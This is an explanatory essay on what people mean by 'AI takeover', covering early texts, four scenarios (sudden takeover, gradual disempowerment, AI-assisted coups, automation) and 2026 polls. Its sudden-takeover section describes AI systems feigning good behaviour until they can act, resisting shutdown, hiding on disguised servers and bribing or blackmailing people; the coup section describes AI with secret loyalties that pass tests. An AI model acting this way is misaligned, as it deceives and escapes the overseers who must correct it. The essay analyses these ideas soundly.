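# What people mean by an AI takeover, and how the fear could be tested

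## Where does talk of robots "taking over" come from, and why is its meaning unclear?

"AI takeover" covers several feared events in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do work, make decisions or hold power that now belongs to people. In everyday speech, people more often say "the robots are taking over". Some mean that machines will take their jobs. Others mean that software will decide who gets a loan or leaves prison on parole. Still others mean that AI will rule over humanity or wipe it out. Writers have imagined different kinds of takeover since the 1860s.

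The word "robot" is also used loosely. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) point out that some laypeople treat robots and AI as the same thing, although a robot can repeat programmed motions without AI and an AI system needs no body. For AI, they draw on a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. Most of the "robots" people now fear are software of this kind.

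Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, spoke to the Associated Press for a report on a poll in October 2026. His "No. 1 concern" with AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. These two worries have little to do with each other, because a freight company can replace its drivers without any machine intending harm, and killer robots would be dangerous even if nobody lost a job. Theusch did not say "take over" himself, but people use the phrase for both. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, the Los Angeles Times report on the same poll, says that about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under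 human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. To act on these results, a politician would need to know whether people meant these as separate demands.

Other current uses of "taking over" have different meanings. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the communication professor Katherine Ognyanova speaks of people's concern about "AI taking over high-stakes tasks". Her survey asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. The polling firm YouGov summed up its interviews as a demand for AI that helps without taking over, which could apply to any of these cases. A single encyclopedia article on AI takeover can cover the employment of 22-to-25-year-olds, driverless cars, AI-made pictures and human extinction.

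### Ambiguity, vagueness and under-specification

Three separate faults are at work in these examples, and each needs its own repair.

"AI will take over" is ambiguous because it could be true in one sense and false in another. Machines could do all the paid work in a country whose elected government still ran it, and an AI system could in principle seize control of a country where most people still had jobs. Writers can avoid this ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

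Ambiguity does the most harm when an argument starts with one meaning and ends with another. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain cite forecasts that put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38% according to superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) and 3% according to AI experts. They conclude that the threat of AI "completely taking over" is low, and then ask what drives the public's concern. Yet the negative perceptions they collect under "robots taking over" are largely about job displacement, biased decisions and AI that departs from human values. An estimate of extinction risk has no bearing on whether a truck driver will lose his job or a hiring program discriminates against women, so Theusch could accept the 0.38% figure and have as much reason to worry about his job as before. (Whether 3% is low when the outcome is extinction is a separate question.) Hilliard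 and colleagues see a lack of education about AI as one of the greatest drivers of the fear. That may be right for some people, but it can't be inferred from the extinction forecasts unless those people were afraid of extinction.

The phrase is also vague, even after the speaker has chosen a meaning. A vague term has clear cases but no exact boundary between them: a million grains of sand make a heap, one grain doesn't, and nobody can name the grain at which the heap begins. In the Rutgers sense, for example, "taking over" means that AI takes over decisions. In an online Rutgers survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final call unsupervised in any of the five areas. The answers were weighted to match the population, but the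 sample wasn't random, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution. The gap between support for assisting and support for deciding is still too wide for this to change the overall finding.

It is unclear when AI stops assisting people and starts taking over. Suppose a manager receives a ranked list of applicants from a program and, after a glance, approves the top name every time. Formally, a human has made the final decision. Now suppose she may overrule the program but must justify it in writing each time, and her bonus depends on speed. An observer could know every fact about this office and still be unsure whether AI had taken over its hiring, because the term has no clear boundary. Hilliard and colleagues face the same difficulty at a larger scale when they describe misaligned AI, such as a hiring or criminal justice system that discriminates, as the first step on a path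 towards humanity's loss of agency. If such a path exists, it matters how many steps it has and which ones people could still reverse. The usual way to resolve this vagueness is to set a threshold for, say, the share of decisions that no human has the time or authority to reverse. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but people can check whether it has been crossed.

The third fault is under-specification. A claim can have one meaning and a sharp boundary and still leave out who acts, how, and when. "AI will forcibly remove every elected government on Earth" is neither ambiguous nor especially vague, but it leaves open whether this would be done by one AI system, many AI systems, or a general using one.

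Researchers have more precise terms for some of what "taking over" leaves unclear. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and *misuse* is when people deliberately use AI to do harm. Better training and testing might prevent misalignment, but would do little to stop a general whose AI system does exactly what he asks. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, such as running programs or using websites, to reach a goal. A claim about what agents will do is therefore narrower than a claim about "AI". *Existential risk* means a risk, from any cause, of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so job loss does not by itself qualify.

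A *threat model* is an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and under which conditions. Theusch's worry about trucks fits this definition well: freight companies buy self-driving trucks, the trucks take over the long routes, and drivers lose their work. Someone could add dates and numbers to this account and then check whether it happens. In his remark about *Terminator*, Theusch names a culprit and an outcome but doesn't explain how one would lead to the other.

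The *referent* of a phrase is the event or state of affairs it picks out in the world. A phrase can have a clear referent even if the event never happens. For example, most people would recognize "a nuclear war between India and Pakistan" if they saw one. A rough way to test whether a fear has a clear referent is to imagine giving someone several histories of the next thirty years and asking which ones contain what they were afraid of. If they can sort the histories, their fear has a clear referent, even if they have never put it into words. If they can't, or if two people who both say "AI will take over" sort them in opposite ways, then we can't tell from the phrase alone what either of them fears.

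A fear can fail this test and still be reasonable. Someone who wakes to the smell of smoke is right to get out of bed, even without knowing whether it comes from the toaster, the wiring or a neighbour's barbecue. How reasonable a vague fear is depends on how reliable the warning sign is and how burdensome the precaution is. But a vague fear is little help in choosing a remedy, because the right remedy depends on the source of the danger. Water puts out burning paper but is dangerous on live wiring. Theusch said of AI that he didn't know where it was going to land. That is a fair report of uncertainty, and it might justify general caution, but it doesn't help anyone choose between wage insurance for truckers and a limit on autonomous weapons.

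### What the early texts expected machines to take

The meaning of robots "taking over" was already unclear in older texts, so recent films and headlines don't seem to have blurred an originally precise idea.

In an 1863 newspaper piece, the English writer Samuel Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man in the supremacy of the earth. He answered that people were making their own successors by improving their machines. He drew on evolution, suggesting that watches might one day displace clocks, which would die out as some reptiles had. Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed their machinery for fear of what it might become. He imagined machines as a whole taking humanity's top rank among the earth's creatures over generations, with human help at every stage and no need for a revolt.

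The Czech playwright Karel Capek introduced the revolt in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. According to Seton Hill University's web page on the play, Capek wrote it in 1920, it opened in Prague early in 1921, and an English translation followed in 1923. The play popularized the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers of flesh and skin, and they take power in a specific way, by seizing the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. A handbill then orders robots everywhere to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and go back to work. At the end of the third act, their leader Radius declares that "the power of man has fallen" and proclaims the rule of the robots.

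Before any of this, people have stopped having children. Helena, the wife of the factory's director, says this is because the world no longer needs human beings to do its work. Capek's plot therefore contains two takeovers, a slow one in which people become superfluous and a sudden one in which they die. His characters disagree about the cause of the revolt. With the robots outside the fence, Dr. Gall confesses that he secretly altered their temperament, and he believes that they now hate humans because they know themselves to be superior. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall changed only one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, and the demand that led to so many being made. Alquist, the builder, blames the pursuit of profit, while Gall also curses the governments of Europe for teaching robots to fight. These are rival threat models, and they would have called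 for different precautions, such as inspecting the design, capping production or banning robot soldiers. Capek himself complained that critics gave the machines too much attention, and wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the idea in a 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler described in *Erewhon*. The sentence doesn't specify what they would control or how they would gain control. The article *Irony with a Point* notes that just before this, Turing discusses intellectuals who would be afraid of losing their jobs. He moves from that fear to machines in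 control of everything. Theusch also moved from job loss to machine control seventy-five years later, but wrote about truckers rather than intellectuals.

The mathematician I. J. Good was mainly hopeful about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better one, which could presumably do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to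 tell us how to keep it under control".

In Good's account, machines take over the work of invention, and people hand it to them gladly. Whether machines also take control depends entirely on that last condition, which Good states without showing how anyone could meet it. Later writers sometimes omit the condition. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the whole sentence, but a passage in Gizmodo ends the quotation at "need ever make", so it reads as a prediction about invention, with no mention of control.

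In 1997 Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, published *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. He thought machine rule was almost inevitable once machines became more intelligent than people, and unlike Turing he described some of the steps that could lead to it. He argued that economic incentives drive automation, that arms races push armies to give their robots more autonomy, and that machines become harder to switch off as they modify themselves in the direction of a "will to survive". John Durant answered in the *New Statesman* that computers express human power rather than threaten it, since "we use the machines; they don't use us". Don Braben complained in *New Scientist* that Warwick never defined intelligence, although his whole case rests on it. The first edition's blurb predicted robots with the brain power of cats within five years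 and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. Even if these predictions about intelligence were right, they would not explain how an intelligent robot would come to rule anything.

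## Which different events have been called an AI takeover?

Writers after Warwick have tried to explain how a clever machine might come to be in charge, and the events they describe have little in common. In a *sudden takeover*, one AI system, or several acting together, quickly seizes decisive control from humans against their will. In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any machine revolting. In an *AI-assisted seizure of power*, a person or small group uses AI to take control over everyone else. People also say "taking over" when they mean automation, in which machines do more of the jobs or make more of the decisions while the same people stay in power.

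Researchers who catalogue AI risks often sort them by features. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity and order. It classes gradual loss of control as "unintentional", "multi-agent" and "non-linear", and lists the other three features only as "variable". Someone who fears a takeover will probably have plainer questions: who acts, what they take, how they take it, how fast, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens to humans.

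| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | AI-assisted seizure of power | Automation of jobs and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One AI system, or many acting together | Nobody in particular; firms, states and consumers each choose AI over people | A person or small group with AI at their command | Employers, banks, courts and other organisations |
| What they take | Decisive control over human affairs | Nothing by force; people lose their influence over economy, culture and state | Control of a state, perhaps of several | Particular tasks, jobs and decisions |
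| By what means | Hacking, deception, human allies, weapons | Competition that punishes whoever keeps humans involved | AI in place of the soldiers and officials a coup normally needs | Ordinary purchases and management decisions |
| How fast | Quickly, perhaps after long preparation | Over years or decades | Quickly in a coup; over years if a leader wears down the checks on his power | Unevenly, trade by trade |
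| Can people undo it? | Probably not, since the AI systems could defeat any resistance | At first yes, later perhaps not | With difficulty | Usually, by rehiring people or changing the law |
| How humans fare | Anything from captivity to extinction | Anything from comfort without influence to destitution | The rulers gain; the rest depend on them | Some lose their income, others gain |

Automation and sudden takeover differ in every row of the table. But gradual disempowerment looks like automation at first and could leave people as powerless as a sudden takeover would. That may be why people use "AI takeover" for everything in the table.

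### Sudden takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His central term is *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A government or a company could also hold such a lead, and any holder might choose not to use it. So Bostrom also needs a reason why a machine would. The argument runs roughly like this:

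1. Someone builds an AI system that far outperforms people at research, planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. The system pursues goals over long stretches of time, rather than answering one question and stopping.
3. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, because they didn't know how to instil the right ones.
4. Money, computing power and protection against shutdown would help it reach almost any goal it might have.
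5. It therefore has a reason to acquire them, and a reason to behave well until it can do so safely.
6. Its lead is so large that nobody can stop the attempt or reverse the result.

Bostrom's example for the fourth step is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Control of the world would help it do that by giving it more metal and keeping people from switching it off.

Usefulness alone doesn't get us to a takeover, however. Someone who wants a cup of coffee might find it useful to own the café, and still just buys the coffee, because buying the café costs too much for the purpose. A machine with a modest goal might likewise do better by cooperating with people than by fighting them. The fifth step is therefore much more convincing if the sixth is true and seizing control is cheap and nearly certain to work. (Joe Carlsmith has put probabilities on a similar chain of premises, which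 helps to show where two people disagree.)

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, covers the sixth step. Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would attack and asks whether they would win. He uses "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. Bostrom had imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could break into computers everywhere, manipulate people and invent cheap, overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky thinks AI with roughly human abilities would be enough, if there were a lot of it.

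Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a company trains a system that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there were billions of them. The starting figure depends on the ratio between the computing power needed for training and for running, which he takes from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, but even a tenth as many copies would outnumber any army.

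Karnofsky grants that switching off servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects the systems to find somewhere safe to run. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or use a company's servers while making it look as if the servers were doing the company's own work. From such a base they could recruit more people, develop weapons and break into military equipment. He would expect some warning signs, but he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of winning together.

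The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is its assumption that AI systems would coordinate. Those several hundred million copies are copies of one system, so they might well share a fault and act alike. But his argument also has to meet the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so each will keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance wouldn't help if AI systems had different goals from humans and were willing to side with each other against us. That's true, but it requires systems built by rival companies and hostile states to side with each other against their owners. Karnofsky openly assumes this at the start, which is fair in a post about who would win, but it means we can't learn from the post how likely the fight is. He thinks anyone who accepts his conclusion should already be worried, since humanity has few things lying around that could end civilisation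 if they "tried", but a reader can agree with that and still want to know why AI systems would try.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers have little say over what a modern AI system ends up pursuing. Developers adjust an enormous set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten adds the example that hardly any men donate to sperm banks on a massive scale, although they know evolution selected for leaving descendants. In the same way, a superintelligent system could understand perfectly what its developers wanted and still pursue something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect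 it to kill everyone by using up the resources people need to live, without hating them.

The comparison supports the third step fairly well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that everyone dies. Evolution only partly missed its target with us, since many people still want children and love the ones they have. If training also misses only partly, an AI system might still care enough about people to leave them alive, especially if doing so required little of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small miss would be fatal in a system powerful enough to remake the world. Whether they are right depends on what training produces in such systems, which a comparison with human history can't settle.

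### Would a capable system want power, or get it?

Steven Pinker argued in a 2018 essay that natural selection gave humans their appetite for dominance, and that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily share it. This is a good objection to Dr. Gall's explanation of the revolt in *R.U.R.*, but a weaker one to Bostrom's argument, in which the paperclip machine seeks power only as a means. Pinker also expects a culture of engineering safety to stop researchers from accidentally releasing a dangerous superintelligence. The strength of this objection, which concerns the third step, depends on whether engineers would find the fault before release and whether their employers would wait for them to fix it.

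Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, sees no reason to build robots with a drive for self-preservation, and says that AI would have no desire to take control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that nobody needs to build the drive in: a robot that has to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. LeCun replied that only foolish builders would give a machine such an open-ended objective without adding safeguards. Both have a point. Russell's robot is harmless if developers can reliably train it to accept shutdown even when shutdown gets in the way of its task, but LeCun's answer fails if they can only make it look as if it accepts shutdown.

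In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection to the argument. They think talk of superintelligence conflates *capability*, what a system can do, with *power*, the ability to change one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes their vision of a world with advanced AI, in which people and organisations mostly keep control and more and more human work consists of controlling AI. On this view, a system could plan better than anyone and still have little power, because somebody has to give it money, equipment and permission first. That happens slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. If Narayanan and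 Kapoor are right, the first and sixth steps could be decades apart, which would give people time to put safeguards in place.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not cautious hospitals. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. It also argues that only a few adopters matter, namely the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. The study is evidence against slow adoption, but it doesn't show that control has changed hands, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still writes the prescription. The AI companies are a much better example, because they can put a new model to work on building the next one without asking a regulator or a hospital board.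 The AI Futures Project expects this loop to carry AI to extreme capabilities within two to ten years.

The forecasters are less sympathetic to the objection that intelligence is too ill-defined to compare. They point out that size is ill-defined too, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. That refutes the claim that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's more important point, about how much power superior intelligence would bring.

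Gradual adoption is also less reassuring than it sounds. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Karnofsky's story in Cold Takes begins with businesses putting AI into everything because it is profitable, while the AI systems mostly behave themselves and wait. Slow adoption would delay the takeover in that story and give people longer to notice something wrong, but it would not prevent it.

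### Gradual disempowerment

Most of the objections to sudden takeover concern an AI system that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without any AI system seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on firms' and states' need for people. Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers that firms have to please. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a dictator has to keep enough of them on his side, because a discontented army can overthrow him or let somebody else do it.

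AI could remove that need. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose out to a competitor that lets AI decide faster, so even managers who dislike the change have to go along with it. As AI replaces workers, households earn less in wages, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits, and have less to gain from educating citizens or listening to them. If machines also do the work of the police and the army, a government no longer has to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to citizens because they hardly tax them.

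Culture changes in the same way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to be at a disadvantage because it needed living people to spread it. An ideology that AI systems write, recommend and pass on to each other could spread without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the healthier systems to rescue the others moves the problem elsewhere. If governments taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would lose their influence over the state, and their dependence on its payments would give it power over them. Meanwhile, AI firms could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

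The outcome could be mild or terrible. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford food and land because AI-run businesses outbid them. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a decade of rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

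Rentier states are the best evidence for this mechanism, but the evidence is mixed. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it had the oil. Pensioners also fit the mechanism poorly, since they do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them and court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live under rules that working people also want to keep, because they hope to grow old themselves. Nobody knows what would happen to those rules if almost no one worked. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI replacing people nearly everywhere, because if humans keep a large share of the work that states and firms need, they also keep their influence over them.

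Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind describe a society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse, while real societies also push back through political movements, legislation and open conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether humans would notice and coordinate, but they argue that pressures in one area weaken resistance in the others, and resistance plays only a small part in their account. Jedlička's objection gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, though resistance could still fail. He also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major upheavals before the technology arrives.

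Paul Christiano had combined the slow and sudden versions in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, AI becomes very good at goals that people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and the world drifts away from things people care about that are harder to measure. In the second, some AI systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them gain it. By then people have gradually handed over much of their control, so when a crisis such as a war sets off many failures at once, they discover that they can't regain it.

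Atoosa Kasirzadeh's contrast between *decisive* and *accumulative* risk also separates fast from slow, but her slow version ends differently. As Jedlička summarises it, decisive risks come from abrupt, dire events. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and lost rights pile up until society can no longer absorb a shock and collapses. AI needn't be running anything by then. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, the economy may be booming when humans lose their place in it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both under "gradual loss of control", so a reader could easily take them for one prediction. It defines the risk by a build-up that ends in a triggering event, then charts a different process, in which people lose their jobs and can't afford to live.

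### Is it a takeover if nobody takes anything?

Gradual disempowerment can be called a takeover because "take over" doesn't always mean seizing something. A general can take over a country, but a daughter can also take over her father's shop when he retires, perhaps to his delight. Gradual disempowerment resembles the shop, except that the father never quite decides to retire. He lets his daughter do the accounts, then the ordering, then the hiring, and eventually finds that he can't run the shop and that she no longer consults him.

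The phrase "AI takeover" isn't wrong for the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it is likely to mislead, because most people who hear it will expect a revolt and look for a culprit. Developers might test every AI system for hidden hostility, find none, and conclude that the danger was over. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the drift could continue even while each system did exactly what its user asked. They contrast their idea with "abrupt takeover scenarios", and it seems wise to follow them and say "disempowerment" when no one has seized power.

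### AI-assisted seizure of power

A coup does have a culprit, and usually needs a good many accomplices. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry that AI could do the work of such people without ever refusing. They set out three routes:

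- A head of state or of a company could replace officials, soldiers or staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, rather than to the law or the institution.
- Someone who helps to build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty. It would pass ordinary tests, and an army or government might adopt it widely before anyone found out.
- A few people, most likely at a leading AI company or in government, could get sole access to systems that are exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons, while everyone else makes do with weaker ones.

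The plotters could then turn a country's own automated forces against it, build their own forces, or help an elected leader weaken the courts and the press until nobody could remove him. None of this requires AI with goals of its own, and the danger in the first route is that the automated forces would obey the plotters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption applies here too. Loyal software can't replace a regiment until the army has handed the regiment's work to machines, which leaves time to make rules about whose orders the machines follow. The third route needs less time, because its plotters would already be inside the organisation with the best AI.

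The precautions differ from those against a sudden takeover. If many independent groups have access to advanced AI, a would-be dictator will find it harder to get far ahead of them. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but denies that it helps against AI systems that side with each other. In that case, wider access could mean more such systems.

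The two events can also overlap. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human plotter would make things very easy for misaligned AI. To seize power with AI, he would have to trust it with power, and he couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. The commenter adds that if the AI systems then handed everything back to him, this would be a sign that their training had worked. Karnofsky imagines the reverse, with AI systems recruiting human helpers. To an outside observer, the early stages of the two might look identical, with a few people and a great many AI systems gathering money and weapons. The observer could tell them apart only by knowing whether the people could overrule the AI systems or the other way around.

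### Automation of jobs and decisions

Theusch could lose his job to a self-driving truck without any of this, and the next election would take place as planned.

Hilliard and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could heavily affect 24% of clerical tasks but only 1 to 4% of tasks in other kinds of work. They add that it typically supports workers rather than replacing them. Estimates like these go out of date quickly, and even an accurate one would not show who governs.

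People handed decisions to machines long before the current wave of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of programs that predict what individuals will do, including who will commit another crime and which children are at risk of abuse. They report, in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, that most of these programs rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Such programs can do serious harm. One meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals and swamped staff with false alarms. But the hospitals had bought the program and could get rid of it. A defendant who stays in jail because of a risk score is held by an institution that people run, and he can at least try to take those people to court.

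Automation is also the first stage of gradual disempowerment, and it is hard to say when one turns into the other. During the twentieth century, machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries, and those countries did not lose their democracies. People moved to factories and offices, where employers needed them as much as farmers had. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern because it may compete with humans in almost every kind of thinking at once, including in any new jobs that appear. On their account, a truck driver who loses his job to AI and finds other decent work has lived through automation, but it becomes gradual disempowerment if neither he nor most other people can find such work and governments and firms no longer need them for anything else.

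### Takeover and extinction

The predictions "AI will take over" and "AI will kill us all" can each come true without the other, though people often treat them as the same. In the comparison below, a takeover means that AI systems, or a few people using them, gain control that the rest of humanity can't take back.

| | Some humans survive | Humans go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Misaligned AI runs the world for its own ends and leaves people alive | A superintelligent system seizes control and uses up what people need to live |
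| No takeover | Self-driving trucks replace drivers under the same elected government | Terrorists use AI to design a disease that kills everyone, themselves included |

Karnofsky's overview of AI on Cold Takes has a useful comparison for the first cell, which is that humans, rather than other animals, run today's world. Many animals survive, some very comfortably, but none has any say in where we build roads. A human dictatorship that relied on AI to stay in power would belong in the same cell. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the outcome in the second cell, and Theusch fears the one in the third. In the fourth, humans use AI as a tool and nobody rules afterwards. Better control of AI systems' goals would not by itself have stopped the terrorists, although systems that refused to help them might have.

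The table also shows what is missing from the 3% extinction forecast that Hilliard and colleagues read as a low chance of takeover. It covers the right-hand column, with the terrorists in it and the surviving subjects of a machine government left out. In symbols, with *T* for takeover and *E* for extinction through AI:

P(*E*) = P(*T* and *E*) + P(*E* without *T*)

P(*T*) = P(*T* and *E*) + P(*T* without *E*)

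If P(*E*) is 3%, the chance of a takeover that also kills everyone is at most 3%. The chance of any takeover could be lower or much higher, because the forecast contains no information about P(*T* without *E*). *Existential risk* doesn't match either column, because it also covers some outcomes with survivors.

A takeover can also move from one cell to another over time, so a forecast about whether people survive it needs a date. Kulveit and colleagues think that people who had lost all influence might eventually be unable to feed themselves, so a takeover that everyone survived for the first decade could still end in extinction decades later.

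## What do people who say they fear AI have in mind?

The Associated Press interviewed Theusch while covering a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People could give that answer because they expect to lose their jobs, no longer trust videos, or expect machines to seize power. To find out which, pollsters have to ask about each danger separately or let people answer in their own words.

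Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults in late September 2026. According to Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

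So about half the country thinks a human would be the source of the danger. Many people who fear for human survival may be thinking of something more like terrorists with an engineered disease, or a dictator with an army of drones, than a machine revolt.

Quinnipiac's 33% leaves out people who feared AI acting by itself but feared people misusing it more, because the poll asked which danger concerned them *more*. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults a week earlier and reported on each danger separately. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people and, in line with Quinnipiac's result, even more worry that people will use the models to do it.

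"Humans using AI" is also a broad category. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that many respondents had other countries in mind. Others may have meant AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that big majorities saw the companies' top motives as gaining power for themselves and replacing workers. This is a fear about people, but not yet a fear of an AI-assisted seizure of power, because a company can gain power just by selling a lot of software.

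Gradual disempowerment has no place in Quinnipiac's choice, because it needs neither a human who means harm nor an agent that attacks. Something closer to it appears in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of people who saw a "high risk" of each of several outcomes:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
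- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- more economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

The 62% are worried about people's abilities, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about people's influence. Someone could keep excellent judgement and still have no say in a country whose government needed neither their taxes nor their labour. The item on hacking is ambiguous, because it could mean an AI agent that breaks into a bank by itself or one that does so on a criminal's instructions, and Quinnipiac's respondents saw a big difference between those.

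### What people bring up themselves

The pollsters chose the dangers in all of these polls, but in April 2026 YouGov let people choose their own subject. An AI interviewer asked 1,184 American adults what they would want to say if they could speak directly to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. It suggested that they talk about their feelings, experiences, hopes or concerns, but named no particular danger. Its follow-up questions depended on each person's answers, and no conversation went beyond 12 questions. The respondents had agreed to chat with an AI interviewer, so they don't represent the country, and people who dread AI may well have stayed away.

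YouGov then used AI to sort the conversations into 13 themes. The most common was AI's usefulness in everyday life, which 63% mentioned. Corporate responsibility came up in 32% of the interviews, jobs and the economy in 29%, privacy in 21%, "long term existential risk" in 20%, governance in 19%, health in 18%, and the environment in 12%.

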